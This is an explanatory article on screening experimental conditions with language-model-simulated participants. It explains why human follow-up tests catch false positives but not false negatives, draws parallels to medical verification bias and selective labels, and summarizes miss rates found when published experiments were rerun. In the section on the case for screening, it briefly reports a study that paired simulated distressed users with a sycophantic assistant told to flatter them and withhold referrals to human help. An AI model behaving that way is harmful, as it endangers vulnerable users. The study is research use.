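# False negatives from screening experimental conditions on simulated participants

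## What does it mean to screen experimental conditions on simulated participants?

Screening on simulated participants is a way of choosing which experiments to run on people. Researchers who have many versions of a treatment first try them all on a large language model, a program that writes text by predicting one word after another. They instruct the model to answer as a human participant would. They then run an experiment with real people on the versions that shifted the model's answers, and usually drop the rest.

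The method is new. In *AI and the transformation of social science research* (2023), Grossmann, Feinberg and colleagues suggested that studies on simulated participants could at least generate hypotheses for researchers to confirm in people. In *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026), Hullman, Broska and colleagues discuss the strategy as "simulate-then-validate", a term they take from the sociologists Austin Kozlowski and James Evans. Screening can fail by passing a condition that has no effect on people or by dropping one that would have had an effect.

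### From a persona to an effect

A simulated participant is a language model that researchers have prompted or trained to answer as a human study participant would. In *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025) describe the usual method and criticize it. The prompt contains a description of the person to imitate, then the stimulus (such as a short story or a message), then the questionnaire.

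The description, or persona, can be a single line. The position paper *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method* (Anthis, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of telling the model that it is a 40-year-old Hispanic man. A persona can also be a short biography. One in *UNEXPECTEDPARROTS* (Hazra, Clark and colleagues, 2026) is a 63-year-old tatami craftsman in Kurashiki who left school at fifteen. Some researchers paste in the transcript of an interview with a real person, and others train the model further on data from past experiments.

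According to *Executable Human Study Programs with Silicon Participants* (2026), simulated behavior varies with the underlying model, the persona, the phrasing of the prompt, the order of the answer options and the response format. "Simulator" therefore has to mean the model, prompts and personas together. Strictly, changing the wording of the prompt creates a different simulator, which may pass different conditions.

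A condition is one version of the treatment, and its effect is the average difference it makes to people's beliefs, feelings or behavior, relative to a control. The simulated effect comes from the same subtraction:

simulated effect = average simulated answer under the condition − average simulated answer under the control

In *Large Language Models Can Predict Results of Social Science Experiments*, Ashokkumar and colleagues (2026) simulated participants in 70 American survey experiments. They prompted GPT-4 to play representative samples of Americans and compared its answers across conditions. To put different questions on one scale, researchers often divide the difference between conditions by the standard deviation (SD) of the answers, a measure of their spread. By convention, 0.2 SD is a small effect.

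A simulation can also test the same participant with and without a treatment, with neither answer affecting the other. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *What Does Matching a Human Intervention Effect Establish?*, reconstructed an experiment whose treatment was a message stating that 79 percent of Americans believe their fellow Americans ought to do something about global warming. They turned each original respondent's earlier answers into a persona, and every persona answered both with and without the message, in independent sessions. A person can't unread the message, so a human experiment of this kind has to compare different people, whose differences add noise. Across this experiment and a second one, Claude Sonnet 5.5 returned valid answers to all 50,906 scored prompts.

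### One screening, step by step

In a hypothetical but typical case, a team has built a chatbot that answers factual questions and wants to know which design choices make users rely more on its answers. The team lists four tones of voice, five levels of expressed certainty and five ways of responding when the user disagrees. Each of the 100 combinations is a condition, and a plain version of the chatbot is the control.

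The team needs an outcome to measure, and studies on people offer several. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) compared a warm chatbot with a neutral one and recorded whether participants chose the same answer as the chatbot. The Rel-A.I. experiment showed people the beginning of an AI system's answer and asked whether they would rely on the completed answer or look the matter up themselves. *Can LLM User-Proxies Stand In for Humans in Reliance Measurement?* (Wang and Hu, 2026) reran that experiment with language models in place of people, to test whether simulated participants could be used to prioritize conditions for a human study. Our team uses the Rel-A.I. choice between relying on the answer and looking the matter up.

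The team then writes 1,000 personas and has each one talk to all 101 versions of the chatbot in separate conversations. The simulated user makes the choice at the end of each conversation, which gives 101,000 choices. The team computes 100 simulated effects from these choices, uses them to pick 20 conditions, and drops the other 80. For the human confirmation, the team recruits people, assigns them at random to the 20 selected versions or the control, and measures the effects again using only the human answers.

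Screening reduces how many people must be recruited. An experiment needs roughly 390 people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect of 0.2 SD at the usual 5 percent significance level. Testing every condition would therefore take about 39,000 people, compared with about 8,200 for testing 20 conditions and the control.

### Passing by threshold and passing by rank

The team could have picked its 20 conditions by setting a threshold, so that a condition passes if its simulated effect is large enough or statistically significant. Or it could have ranked the conditions by simulated effect and passed the top *k*, with *k* fixed by the budget. The two rules produce different false negatives, though people tend to describe both as picking "the promising ones."

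Statistical significance is a poor threshold here because simulated participants are cheap enough to run in very large numbers. With 1,000 independent simulated participants per group, an effect has to reach about 0.09 SD to be significant at the 5 percent level, but with 100,000 per group, 0.009 SD is enough. Whether a condition passes then depends partly on how many simulated participants the team chose to run. A threshold on effect size avoids that problem but needs a trustworthy scale, and simulators tend to exaggerate effects. As Hullman and colleagues point out, simulated answers also often vary less than human ones, which distorts any effect expressed in standard deviations.

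If a simulation exaggerates every effect by the same factor, the ranking of conditions stays the same. Some researchers, whose proposal Hullman and colleagues discuss, would therefore use simulations only to find the strongest interventions in a set. Wang and Hu similarly write that a screening instrument must preserve the ordering of conditions, whereas a substitute for human data must also reproduce the distances between conditions and the baseline level.

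The drawback of ranking is that *k* does not depend on how many conditions work. The rule passes 20 conditions even when none of the 100 affects anybody, and it drops the condition ranked twenty-first however large its effect. Hullman and colleagues add that a simulated ranking is less precise than its order implies, and that only comparison with human data can show how much less. For example, the conditions ranked fifteenth and thirtieth may be effectively tied.

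### The four possible outcomes

Suppose someone knew the truth about all 100 chatbot versions, and 20 of them really do change how much people rely on the answers. The screening might sort them like this (the numbers are made up):

| | Real effect on people | No real effect on people | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Passes the screening** | 12 true positives | 8 false positives | 20 |
| **Screened out** | 8 false negatives | 72 true negatives | 80 |
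| **Total** | 20 | 80 | 100 |

Screening can pass a condition that has no real effect on people, which is a false positive, or drop one that does, which is a false negative. Wang and Hu's replay shows how false negatives could arise. In the human data, people relied on answers to college mathematics questions about 90 percent of the time when the wording was confident and about 15 percent when it was hesitant. The smallest model Wang and Hu tried, with half a billion parameters, chose to look the answer up in every one of these trials, so every simulated effect was exactly zero. That model is tiny by current standards and isn't a fair test of the method, but a team that screened certainty wording on it with a threshold would have dropped every version.

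Three rates summarize the table. Sensitivity is the share of conditions with real effects that pass the screening, here 12 out of 20, or 60 percent. Specificity is the share of conditions without real effects that the screening drops, 72 out of 80, or 90 percent. The false omission rate is the share of dropped conditions that have real effects, 8 out of 80, or 10 percent.

Sensitivity and the false omission rate both concern the same eight missed conditions, and it is easy to mix them up. Sensitivity tells the team how much of what was there to find it kept. The false omission rate describes the discard pile. If *p* is the share of all conditions that have real effects, then

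false omission rate = (1 − sensitivity) × *p* / [(1 − sensitivity) × *p* + specificity × (1 − *p*)]

Because the false omission rate depends on *p*, it can be low even when the screening discards a large share of the real effects. If sensitivity stays at 60 percent and specificity at 90 percent, but only 5 of the 100 versions have real effects, the false omission rate falls to about 2 percent. The screening still loses two of the five real effects.

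These rates depend on how large an effect must be before the team counts it as real, since almost any change to a chatbot probably affects people slightly. Under a ranking rule, the budget also limits sensitivity. If 20 conditions work and the team has the budget to test only 10, screening will miss half of the working conditions even with a perfect simulator, and those misses count as false negatives.

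### Replacement and questionnaire repair

Much of the argument about simulated participants concerns a more ambitious use than screening, in which they replace people. In what Hullman and colleagues call "validate-then-simulate", researchers show that a model matches human results in some studies, then treat its answers as human data in related studies without running those studies on people. The simulated effect is then the finding, whereas in screening it is only a reason to run or not run a human experiment. Statistical calibration, a third use, combines a smaller set of human answers with a larger set of simulated ones and uses the human answers to correct the model's errors. It therefore requires people to take part in the study whose effect the researchers want to estimate.

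Schröder and colleagues conclude that researchers must validate language models against human responses for every new application. That objection is nearly fatal to replacing human participants with simulated ones, since a researcher who has to collect the human data anyway gains little. But a defender of screening can reply that screening already includes human validation, and this is correct for the conditions that pass.

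Researchers also run simulated participants through a draft study to find badly worded questions. In Hazra and colleagues' system, 50 personas work through a questionnaire while the software records the model's reasoning before each answer. One draft question asked how often respondents had encountered AI-made content in the past month. Personas with little knowledge of AI reasoned that they might not be good at spotting it and answered "rarely", while knowledgeable ones answered "often". The answers therefore reflected the ability to detect AI-made content as well as exposure to it. The simulated answers don't have to be accurate for this purpose, because a question open to several readings is defective even if simulated participants produced those readings. Screening conditions does require accurate answers, because it uses them as predictions, and a wrong prediction can lead researchers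 to drop a condition from the study.

### The case for screening

Screening on simulated participants saves time and money, but the better argument for it is the number of possible designs. Hullman and colleagues give the example of a researcher who suspects that mindfulness exercises make students more inclined to study. There are many ways to design the exercise and measure the inclination, and even if the theory is broadly right, only a small fraction of the combinations will show the effect, so the researcher has to search for one that does. Small human pilots are a poor way to search because their results are noisy and a significant result is often a fluke. A simulator can produce many answers for every design, which removes most of the noise but leaves whatever bias the model has.

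The number of combinations also multiplies in studies of chatbots. *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health* (2026) crossed five psychiatric vulnerabilities with six kinds of conversational intent to get 30 simulated users, and had each user talk repeatedly to each of nine chatbots. This makes 270 pairings of user and chatbot, and testing variations in the chatbots' design would add more.

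Simulated participants also let researchers test conditions that no ethics board would allow on people. Grossmann and colleagues mention research on online sexual predators. *DIAL* (2025) presents a method for simulating the users of a mental health chatbot and says that it permits rapid iteration without exposing real users to poor versions. *Who Attributes a Mind to Whom?* (2026) paired simulated users, some of them in severe distress, with a sycophantic assistant, which flattered and agreed with them and was instructed not to point them toward human help. This could not have been done with distressed people. The simulated users responded only slightly to the sycophancy, and the paper warns against reading this as evidence that such an assistant is safe. A team that screens out a condition because its simulated effect is small comes close to making that inference.

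Interest goes beyond a few enthusiasts. Ashokkumar and colleagues surveyed 460 social scientists about how they would probably use such predictions, and used their archives to assess two applications, pilot testing and selecting interventions. Anthis and colleagues think researchers can already use simulations, cautiously, in exploratory work, where "surfacing interesting possibilities can be more important than avoiding false positives". That describes exploratory work fairly, but it assumes that the simulator surfaces those possibilities.

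Hullman and colleagues are more cautious about the benefits, and they too worry mostly about false positives. Many effects in social science are small and most candidate hypotheses are false, so a slight bias in the model could fill the list of passing designs with effects that do not exist in people. They come closest to discussing false negatives when they relay Lisa Messeri and Molly Crockett's concern that scientists who rely on language models may believe they are exploring every testable hypothesis while exploring a narrower set. Hullman and colleagues also propose that laboratories report how they used simulations in discovery alongside their final human results, so that the field can learn how reliable the rankings are. This record would be useful, but under simulate-then-validate it would include human results only for the designs that passed.

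## Why do human tests correct false positives but not false negatives?

A condition gets a human result only if somebody tests it on people, and under screening the simulated effects determine which conditions those are. The asymmetry between false positives and false negatives follows in four steps:

1. Only an experiment on people can show whether a condition has a real effect on people.
2. The team runs that experiment on every condition that passes the screening and on no others.
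3. A false positive has passed the screening, so the team tests it and finds no effect.
4. A false negative has not passed, so the team never tests it and never learns of the effect.

Step 3 is slightly idealized. A human experiment with an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect will miss one such effect in five, and at the 5 percent significance level about one ineffective condition in twenty will seem to work. But the team knows roughly how common these errors are, because it chose the sample size, and it can repeat the experiment on any condition it doubts. Rejecting the conclusion therefore requires disputing one of the first two steps, by arguing that past experiments can replace new ones or that other people will test what the team dropped.

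### What the human results can identify

Suppose a team screens 200 conditions on simulated participants. It drops the 140 that fail and tests the 60 that pass on people, finding real effects in 28 of them. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume that the human experiments make no errors.

Statisticians call a quantity identified if unlimited data of the kind a study collects would pin it down. The share of passed conditions that have real effects is identified here: it is 28 out of 60, or 47 percent. The other rates depend on *m*, the number of real effects among the 140 dropped conditions:

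sensitivity = 28 / (28 + *m*)

false omission rate = *m* / 140

specificity = (140 − *m*) / (172 − *m*)

The team has no observation that bears on *m*, which could be anything from 0 to 140.

| Missed effects (*m*) | Share of passed conditions confirmed | Sensitivity | False omission rate | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 47% | 100% | 0% | 81% |
| 7 | 47% | 80% | 5% | 81% |
| 14 | 47% | 67% | 10% | 80% |
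| 28 | 47% | 50% | 20% | 78% |
| 65 | 47% | 30% | 46% | 70% |
| 140 | 47% | 17% | 100% | 0% |

Nobody would believe the last row, in which every dropped condition works, but the data don't rule it out. Narrowing the range much takes a surprisingly strong assumption. If the team assumes that its simulator does no worse than picking conditions at random, then dropped conditions have real effects no more often than passed ones do. In that case *m* is at most 65 and sensitivity is at least 30 percent, the same as passing 60 of the 200 conditions at random. Even this modest assumption can fail for a particular kind of effect if the simulator regularly fails to show it.

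More data of the same kind doesn't help identify false negatives. Adding simulated participants makes the 200 simulated effects more precise, and adding human participants to the existing tests makes the team more certain of its 28 confirmations, but neither provides human data on the 140 untested conditions.

Schultzberg (2026), in *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?*, proves a general version of this for software companies. He considers a rule that uses automated scores to decide whether a product change is shipped immediately, dropped immediately or sent to an A/B test, which is a randomized experiment on users. Under this rule, the company observes outcomes only for the changes it A/B tests. He shows that the observed data are exactly consistent with any error rate between 0 and 100 percent among the changes shipped without a test. Screening on simulated participants is a rule of this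 type with only two options, test or drop, and the same argument applies to what it drops.

The one-sided record can also distort efforts to improve the simulator. A team with 32 false positives will look for a prompt or cutoff that produces fewer. Stricter screening will often achieve this, and human tests will then confirm a larger share of the passed conditions in the next round. The team can check whether the stricter version would have kept its 28 confirmed effects, but not how it changes the screening of kinds of effects that never passed.

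### How invented effects crowd out real ones

A simulator that exaggerates effects can cause false negatives, just as an insensitive one can, when conditions are ranked and the testing budget is fixed. When conditions only have to pass a threshold, false negatives come mostly from insensitive simulators, because exaggerated effects pass and the human tests then remove the false positives.

Suppose that 50 of the same 200 conditions have real effects. The simulator predicts an effect of about 0.2 SD for each of them, but it also predicts effects of 0.3 SD for 32 conditions that do nothing. The team has the budget to test the top 60. The 32 false positives rank highest, which leaves 28 places for the 50 real effects, so the team drops the other 22 and sensitivity is 56 percent. The human tests then find 28 real effects among 60 conditions, exactly as before, and the team can't tell from that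 result that the simulator had predicted the 22 missing effects.

A threshold of 0.1 SD would have passed all 82 conditions and missed no real effects, but it would have required 22 more groups of about 390 people each. A false positive therefore wastes money under a threshold, while under a ranking rule it can take the place of a condition with a real effect, which then goes untested. The team could find some of the missed effects by testing lower-ranked conditions after the first round has identified the 32 false positives, but that would require a second budget.

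Exaggerated effects distort the ranking only when the exaggeration is uneven, and there is evidence that it often is. Hullman and colleagues cite Cui, Li and Zhou's (2025) replication of 156 psychology and management experiments, in which language models produced significant results for up to 83 percent of the effects that were not significant in human samples. The figure varied by model, and a significant effect in a large simulation may be tiny. Still, a ranking could realistically include many invented effects, and the real effects most at risk of being screened out are the small ones near the cutoff.

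### Biopsies, apples and bail

Medical researchers have dealt with the same problem for decades. Prostate-specific antigen (PSA) is a blood protein that tends to be higher in men with prostate cancer, and doctors have typically recommended a biopsy only when it exceeds a threshold such as 4 ng/ml. In *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, Cronin and Vickers (2008) point out that this leaves little information about how many men below the threshold have cancer. Researchers who calculate a test's sensitivity from the biopsied patients alone usually overestimate it, an error known as verification bias.

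In Cronin and Vickers' hypothetical example, 500 patients have a scan. Of the 100 with abnormal scans, 75 have a biopsy, which finds disease in 50. Of the 400 with normal scans, 40 have a biopsy, which finds disease in 5. Counting only biopsied patients gives a sensitivity of 50 out of 55, or 91 percent. But 5 in 40 suggests about 50 in 400, and scaling up both groups lowers the sensitivity to 57 percent. Colin Begg and Robert Greenes published the standard version of this correction in 1983. It requires biopsies of some patients with normal scans, but conditions screened out on simulated participants are normally not tested on humans. Counting only the tested conditions among the 200 would give a sensitivity of 28 out of 28, and the same method would give 100 percent for any simulator.

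According to *Verification problems in diagnostic accuracy studies*, a test's predictive values are still unbiased if the test result alone determines who gets the definitive examination. One of these values is the share of positive results that are correct, which corresponds to the 47 percent in the example.

Medical researchers have often overlooked the problem. *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy* cites a review in which 54 percent of 112 studies in major journals had verification bias.

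The Prostate Cancer Prevention Trial illustrates what researchers can find when they examine people whom a test has cleared. It enrolled nearly 19,000 men with PSA levels of 3 ng/ml or under, followed them for seven years, and offered all of them a biopsy at the end. According to *Getting It Right*, more than half of the men in the placebo group who were found to have cancer had had normal PSA tests and physical examinations throughout. *Kallikreins as Biomarkers for Prostate Cancer* reports that about 15 percent of men with a normal examination and a PSA below 4 had cancer. The first figure is inflated because the trial admitted only men with low PSA, and some prostate cancers grow so slowly that they never do harm. Counting missed cancers without considering their severity therefore overstates the loss, as does including very small effects in a count of missed experimental effects.

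Learning theorists study a version of this problem in which the learner can improve as it goes. *Apple tasting and nearly one-sided learning* (Helmbold, Littlestone and Long, 1992) introduced a model in which an algorithm accepts or rejects each item in a sequence and gets feedback only on the items it accepts. A taster who is convinced that green apples are bad will never bite one, and so will never find out otherwise. To learn, the algorithm must sometimes accept an item that it expects to be bad.

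One-sided feedback makes learning slower as well as lopsided. If some rule in a known set classifies every item correctly, an algorithm that gets feedback on every item can keep its total mistakes below a fixed limit, however many items it sees. *Deterministic Apple Tasting* shows that when a deterministic algorithm gets only one-sided feedback, its number of mistakes grows, for some sets of rules, roughly with the square root of the number of items.

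In the courts, this problem is called selective labels. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) uses the example of bail, where we can observe whether a defendant would fail to return to court only if the judge releases that defendant. Released defendants are not a random sample, so a program's accuracy on them is weak evidence of its accuracy on the people in jail. *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D'Amour, 2025) describes the general difficulty that the data for judging a new decision system come from the old system it is supposed to improve on.

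Bail is harder to analyze than screening in one respect. Judges see things in court that never enter the records, so researchers can't fully reconstruct why one defendant was released and another wasn't, whereas a screening team has on file the simulated effect that led it to drop each condition. Schultzberg draws the same contrast for his product rule. If the team assumes a particular mathematical relationship between simulated and human effects, such as a straight line with constant scatter, it can fit that relationship to the conditions it tested and extend it to those it dropped. But it can't test whether that relationship holds for the dropped conditions. Reweighting the tested cases, a common statistical remedy for unrepresentative samples, also fails because it divides by each case's probability of being in the sample, which is zero for a dropped condition. *Learning under selective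 labels in the presence of expert consistency* likewise argues that standard corrections often fail even if the records contain everything the decision-makers saw.

### Does accuracy on past experiments fill the gap?

A defender of screening can reply that the team does know something about the 140 dropped conditions, because researchers have compared simulators with many past human experiments. If a simulator detected 90 percent of the real effects in those experiments, it presumably detected about 90 percent this time.

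In *Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing*, Spotify researchers Persson, Schultzberg and Ankargren (2026) give two conditions that are together sufficient for using past human data to convert simulated answers into a correct estimate of a human effect. Surrogacy means that the human answer *Y* is independent of the treatment *W*, given the person's background *X* and the simulated answer *Y\**. In other words, once the background and the simulated answer are known, also knowing the treatment doesn't help predict the human answer. Comparability means that simulated and human answers are related in the same way in the new experiment as in the old ones.

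A blind spot is a failure of surrogacy, and no formula for converting simulated answers into human ones can correct it. If the simulated answers are the same with and without the treatment, the converted answers will be the same too, and the estimated effect will be zero.

Persson and colleagues tried the method on 417 A/B tests from the website Upworthy that compared a headline phrased as a question with one that wasn't. Questions lowered the human click rate by 0.116 percentage points. The raw predictions of GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, put the drop at 0.045 points, or 39 percent of the human effect. The best correction they fitted to human data raised this to 0.079 points, which is within sampling error of the human figure but still only about two thirds of it. The test was also easy. Spotify's *When Can LLMs Replace Humans in A/B Tests?*, a summary published in August 2026, calls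 the Upworthy archive "a near-ideal test case" because all the treatments are short texts of the same type.

Past data can show that surrogacy fails for the treatments in those data, but even if it holds for them, that doesn't establish that it holds for an untried treatment. Persson and colleagues illustrate this with a simulation that isn't very convincing, since their estimate was off by 0.12 on a true effect of 0.30 for the old treatment and by 0.14 on a true effect of 0.72 for the new one. The argument doesn't depend on the simulation, though, because a new treatment can always work through a channel that the old ones didn't use, and data on the old ones can't rule that out. Spotify concludes that the case for simulated experiments is weakest for truly new ideas, where such experiments would be most useful.

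Recovering the average effect of one treatment is also different from sorting many treatments. Schultzberg proves that a score can fully account for the treatment's effect within every experiment and yet give no information, across experiments, about which treatments help and which hurt. Screening depends on the relationship across experiments. In 183 Upworthy comparisons, he found that a language model's ratings of how clear the headlines were explained only about 2 percent of the variation in their effects on clicks. The model rated clarity rather than simulating a reader, so this result doesn't tell us how well simulated participants would work, but it shows that measuring both the ratings and the effects precisely doesn't guarantee a useful ranking.

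The past experiments may be a skewed sample. If a company ran A/B tests only on changes that had looked good in an informal check, its records lack the changes that looked bad. This gap can make the simulator look better than it is, as well as worse. In one of Schultzberg's calculations, the true relationship explained 60 percent of the variation, but the standard correction for noise returned 100 percent when applied to records that included only above-average scores. If the experiments were published, the model's training data may also include reports of them. Hullman and colleagues note that researchers rarely check for such overlap or validate simulators on entirely new scenarios.

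Accuracy on past experiments can substitute for the missing human results on dropped conditions if the old and new conditions come from the same population and the old experiments included conditions like those the simulator would now drop. That is plausible for a new headline variant when hundreds have already been tested, but much less so for a chatbot behavior that didn't exist last year. It has to be checked again whenever the provider replaces the model.

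Spotify nevertheless recommends using language models to filter out weak ideas before running experiments, provided that the historical data are strong and the new treatment resembles past ones. It advises against substituting simulated outcomes for human ones. Filtering differs from substitution for ideas that pass, since they are then tested on people. But if an idea fails the filter, the team never tests it on people and so has substituted a simulated outcome for a human one.

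### Will somebody else find the missed effect?

Another group sometimes tests the dropped condition on people for its own reasons. This works best for popular topics, where many groups run overlapping experiments. The original team benefits only if the other group chooses its conditions without screening them, or screens them with a simulator that makes different mistakes. If most laboratories use similar models, they may drop the same conditions. The other group also has to publish, and someone has to notice that its result contradicts the earlier decision to drop the condition. Teams seldom publish lists of what they dropped, so at present there is usually no record of that decision to compare with the new result.

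Overlap may shrink in future if researchers drift toward questions that language models handle well, such as reactions to written messages, and away from field experiments or the effects of tone and gesture. Hullman and colleagues raise this possibility and compare it to the way cheap online participants may have narrowed psychology to questions that suit an online survey.

User reports may also reveal a false negative, but only if users encounter the condition and someone can recognize its effect in an individual case. Users will encounter the condition if it is a feature of a product that a company releases anyway, perhaps partly because the simulation showed no harm. They will complain about a chatbot that insults them, and a family may connect a sudden crisis with the conversations that came before it. Similarly, a cancer that a screening test missed can still be found when it causes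 symptoms and the patient goes to a doctor.

Many of the effects that researchers look for have no such symptoms. If a chatbot's tone made people 0.2 SD more willing to rely on its answers, a randomly chosen user of that version would be more reliant than a randomly chosen user of the plain version only about 56 percent of the time. Users couldn't notice this shift, because they don't know how much they would have relied on the other version. It could still matter a great deal across millions of users, but finding it would take an experiment with a control group, which the team decided not to run.

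## How often do simulated participants miss effects that people show?

Researchers can count the effects a simulator misses by using it to rerun experiments whose human results are known. In most of the large reruns, simulators failed to reproduce between a fifth and a half of the effects that people had shown, depending on the task, the model and the type of effect. Few of these comparisons report a false negative rate, because most were designed to test whether simulations could replace human participants. But readers can usually work out how many effects were missed from the published numbers.

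### Replays of published experiments

In *Can Large Language Models Replace Human Subjects?*, Cui, Li and Zhou reran 156 experiments on participants simulated with GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek v3. The simulations missed 19 to 27 percent of main effects, which are average differences between conditions. They missed 37 to 54 percent of interactions, which are effects whose size depends on something else, such as the participant's age or a second treatment.

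Interactions matter for screening because teams often screen combinations, such as the 100 chatbot versions in the earlier example. Suppose a warm tone makes people rely on the chatbot only when it also sounds certain. A simulator can get the average effects of tone and certainty roughly right and still give too low a rank to the one combination that works.

Sensitivity means little without specificity, since a simulator that passes every condition has a sensitivity of 100 percent. The same simulations produced significant results for up to 83 percent of the effects that were nonsignificant in people. At that rate, a significant simulated result was at least as common where people had shown no effect as where they had shown one, so a team using significance as its threshold would have learned almost nothing. This comparison slightly understates how well the simulations did, because an effect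 counted as reproduced only if it was also in the same direction as the human effect, and some of the human null results probably came from samples too small to detect a real effect.

Older work found the same weakness with interactions. *Using Large Language Models to Create AI Personas for Replication* (2024) tested simulated participants on 133 published findings on media effects. The simulated participants reproduced 84 of 111 main effects but only 6 of 22 interactions. Human replications also do worse on interactions, partly because detecting them takes larger samples, so some of the 16 original findings that were missed may have been wrong.

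Simulated participants did worse in a more recent benchmark. Liu, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *Validated Behavioral Hypotheses as a Lens for Evaluating Participant Simulation*, reconstructed 12 well-known experiments and ran them on ten models with four kinds of prompt, ranging from the task alone to one that gave the participant a full life story. They scored only the 45 hypotheses that later human studies had supported. Where people had shown an effect, half of the simulated results showed no effect or one in the opposite direction.

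One of the 12 was Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman's framing experiment. People tend to prefer a certain outcome when the options are worded as gains and a gamble when the same options are worded as losses. The simulated participants often chose the certain option under both wordings, so a team screening the loss wording would have seen little or no effect. In another experiment, students thought their peers were more comfortable with campus drinking than they were themselves. The gap was 1.71 points in the human study, and the median simulated gap was 0.63. An effect that shrinks by almost two thirds might still pass a threshold, but it might be missed if conditions are ranked and the other effects are exaggerated.

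That half is an average over 40 combinations of model and prompt, and some did better. Liu and colleagues score agreement from 0 to 1, where 1 means the simulated and human data always support the same conclusion. The best combination, GPT-5 Nano with a life story, scored 0.59. Most of the ten models were small and cheap, such as Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash. A team might well choose such models for a job that needs 100,000 simulated answers, but they are far from the strongest available.

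The choice of tasks probably explains part of the difference from Cui and colleagues' results. The Cui experiments used written scenarios, while Liu and colleagues also included bargaining games and number-guessing tasks. Claude Haiku 4.5, told to act as a human participant, scored 0.62 on the social psychology experiments and 0.26 on the strategic interaction experiments. Because results vary this much by task, a team needs the miss rate for its own kind of task rather than an overall rate for simulated participants.

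### Do better models miss less?

Larger models often miss fewer effects. *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (2025) compared 11 models on nine laboratory experiments from operations management, the study of how firms handle things like stock and supply. The version of the model Qwen with 7 billion parameters failed to reproduce six of the nine results, while the version with 72 billion failed to reproduce two. Two of the experiments were difficult even for the strongest models.

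Hoq and Weninger (2026), in *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments*, found a similar difference in an experiment in which 522 people rated the accuracy of political headlines either with or without an AI-generated credibility label. The labels accounted for about 0.3 percent of the variation in people's ratings, compared with 0.2 percent for participants simulated with GPT-5.2 and 17 percent for those simulated with Llama 3.2, a model with 3 billion parameters. The effect of the labels appeared with all three models tested. People also rated headlines that favored their own side about half a point higher, on a scale from 0 to 10, than headlines that favored the other side. GPT-5.2 nearly reproduced this gap, but Llama showed none of it.

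Even GPT-5.2 missed a very small interaction. The effect of the labels varied slightly with political affiliation in people, but hardly at all in the simulation. Most teams wouldn't mind missing an interaction this small, but interactions are also the kind of effect that the older models tested by Cui and colleagues missed most often.

Larger models don't always match human results more closely, though. In Liu and colleagues' benchmark, the 20-billion-parameter version of OpenAI's open model GPT OSS came closer to the human results than the 120-billion-parameter version under three of the four kinds of prompt. Richer prompts didn't reliably help either. Telling the models to act as human participants improved agreement on 15 hypotheses and worsened it on another 15, so a team that rewrites its prompt may recover one missed effect and lose another.

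Further training is a more promising remedy. In *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, Kolluri, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained models on 2.9 million answers from about 400,000 people in 210 experiments. The simulations became more accurate, including for studies that weren't in the training set. It is less clear how far the improvement extends to kinds of treatment that none of the 210 experiments used.

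All the models named in these comparisons are older or smaller than the strongest models of late 2026, so the miss rates may already be somewhat out of date. The rates have not necessarily fallen as quickly as models have improved at mathematics or programming, because a model can become much better at solving problems without becoming better at reproducing the answers of people who solve them badly.

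### What a correlation costs

The best evidence in favor of simulated participants is Ashokkumar and colleagues' study of 70 American survey experiments, published in *Nature* in July 2026. The experiments measured 469 effects in 119,330 people. The original researchers had registered their plans in advance and recruited nationally representative samples, so the human results are more trustworthy than most. GPT-4's predicted effects correlated strongly with the real ones. Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues reported a correlation of 0.85, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one, in an earlier working paper on nearly the same data, *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*. Bickley, an economist at Queensland University of Technology, points out in a commentary that the predicted effects were about twice the real size. Uniform exaggeration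 like this wouldn't change how the effects rank.

A correlation of 0.85 sounds as if screening would lose very little. To see what it does lose, suppose that the simulated effects *X* and the real effects *Y* follow a joint normal distribution (a two-dimensional bell curve) with correlation *r*, and that the team passes the half of its conditions with the larger simulated effects. Among the conditions whose real effects are above the median, the share that passes is

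share kept = 1/2 + arcsin(*r*) / π

The formula comes from geometry. If *X* is a condition's simulated effect and *Y* is its real effect, each measured from its average in standard deviations, then *Y* = *rX* + √(1 − *r*²) *Z*, where *Z* is a normal variable independent of *X*. Plotted with coordinates *X* and *Z*, the conditions form a round cloud, so the share of points in a wedge that starts at the center depends only on the wedge's angle. The conditions that pass fill the half of the plane where *X* is positive, an angle of π radians. The conditions with above-median real effects fill another half, tilted by arccos(*r*) from the first. The two halves overlap in a wedge of π − arccos(*r*), which equals π/2 + arcsin(*r*). Dividing by π, the angle of each half, gives the share.

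The middle column of the table uses this formula. The right-hand column is calculated numerically for a team that can test only a fifth of its conditions and wants the fifth with the largest real effects.

| Correlation between simulated and real effects | Above-median effects kept when half pass | Top-fifth effects kept when a fifth pass |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 20% |
| 0.3 | 60% | 33% |
| 0.5 | 67% | 44% |
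| 0.7 | 75% | 56% |
| 0.85 | 82% | 69% |

At a correlation of 0.85, a team that keeps half of its conditions drops 18 percent of those with above-median effects. The chatbot team, which tests 20 of its 100 versions, would miss about 6 of the best 20. At a correlation of 0.5, it would miss about 11.

How much the lost conditions matter depends on what the team wants. Many of them lie close to the cutoff, and others nearly as good take their places. In the same model, screening raises the average real effect of the selected conditions above the overall average by *r* times as much as perfect selection would. Screening therefore works well for a company that wants one effective message, since a correlation of 0.85 keeps 85 percent of the possible gain. Researchers who want to know which features of a chatbot affect people lose more, because each dropped condition may be the only one with a particular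 feature.

A team also can't assume that the correlation of 0.85 applies to its own conditions. The 469 effects come from experiments on many different subjects, whereas a screening team usually compares versions of one treatment on one outcome, and the real effects of those versions are likely to be more alike. Suppose that each simulated effect is the real effect plus an independent error, that the errors stay the same size, and that the standard deviation of the real effects is half as large. The correlation falls from 0.85 to 0.63, and the share of above-median effects that the team keeps falls from 82 to 72 percent.

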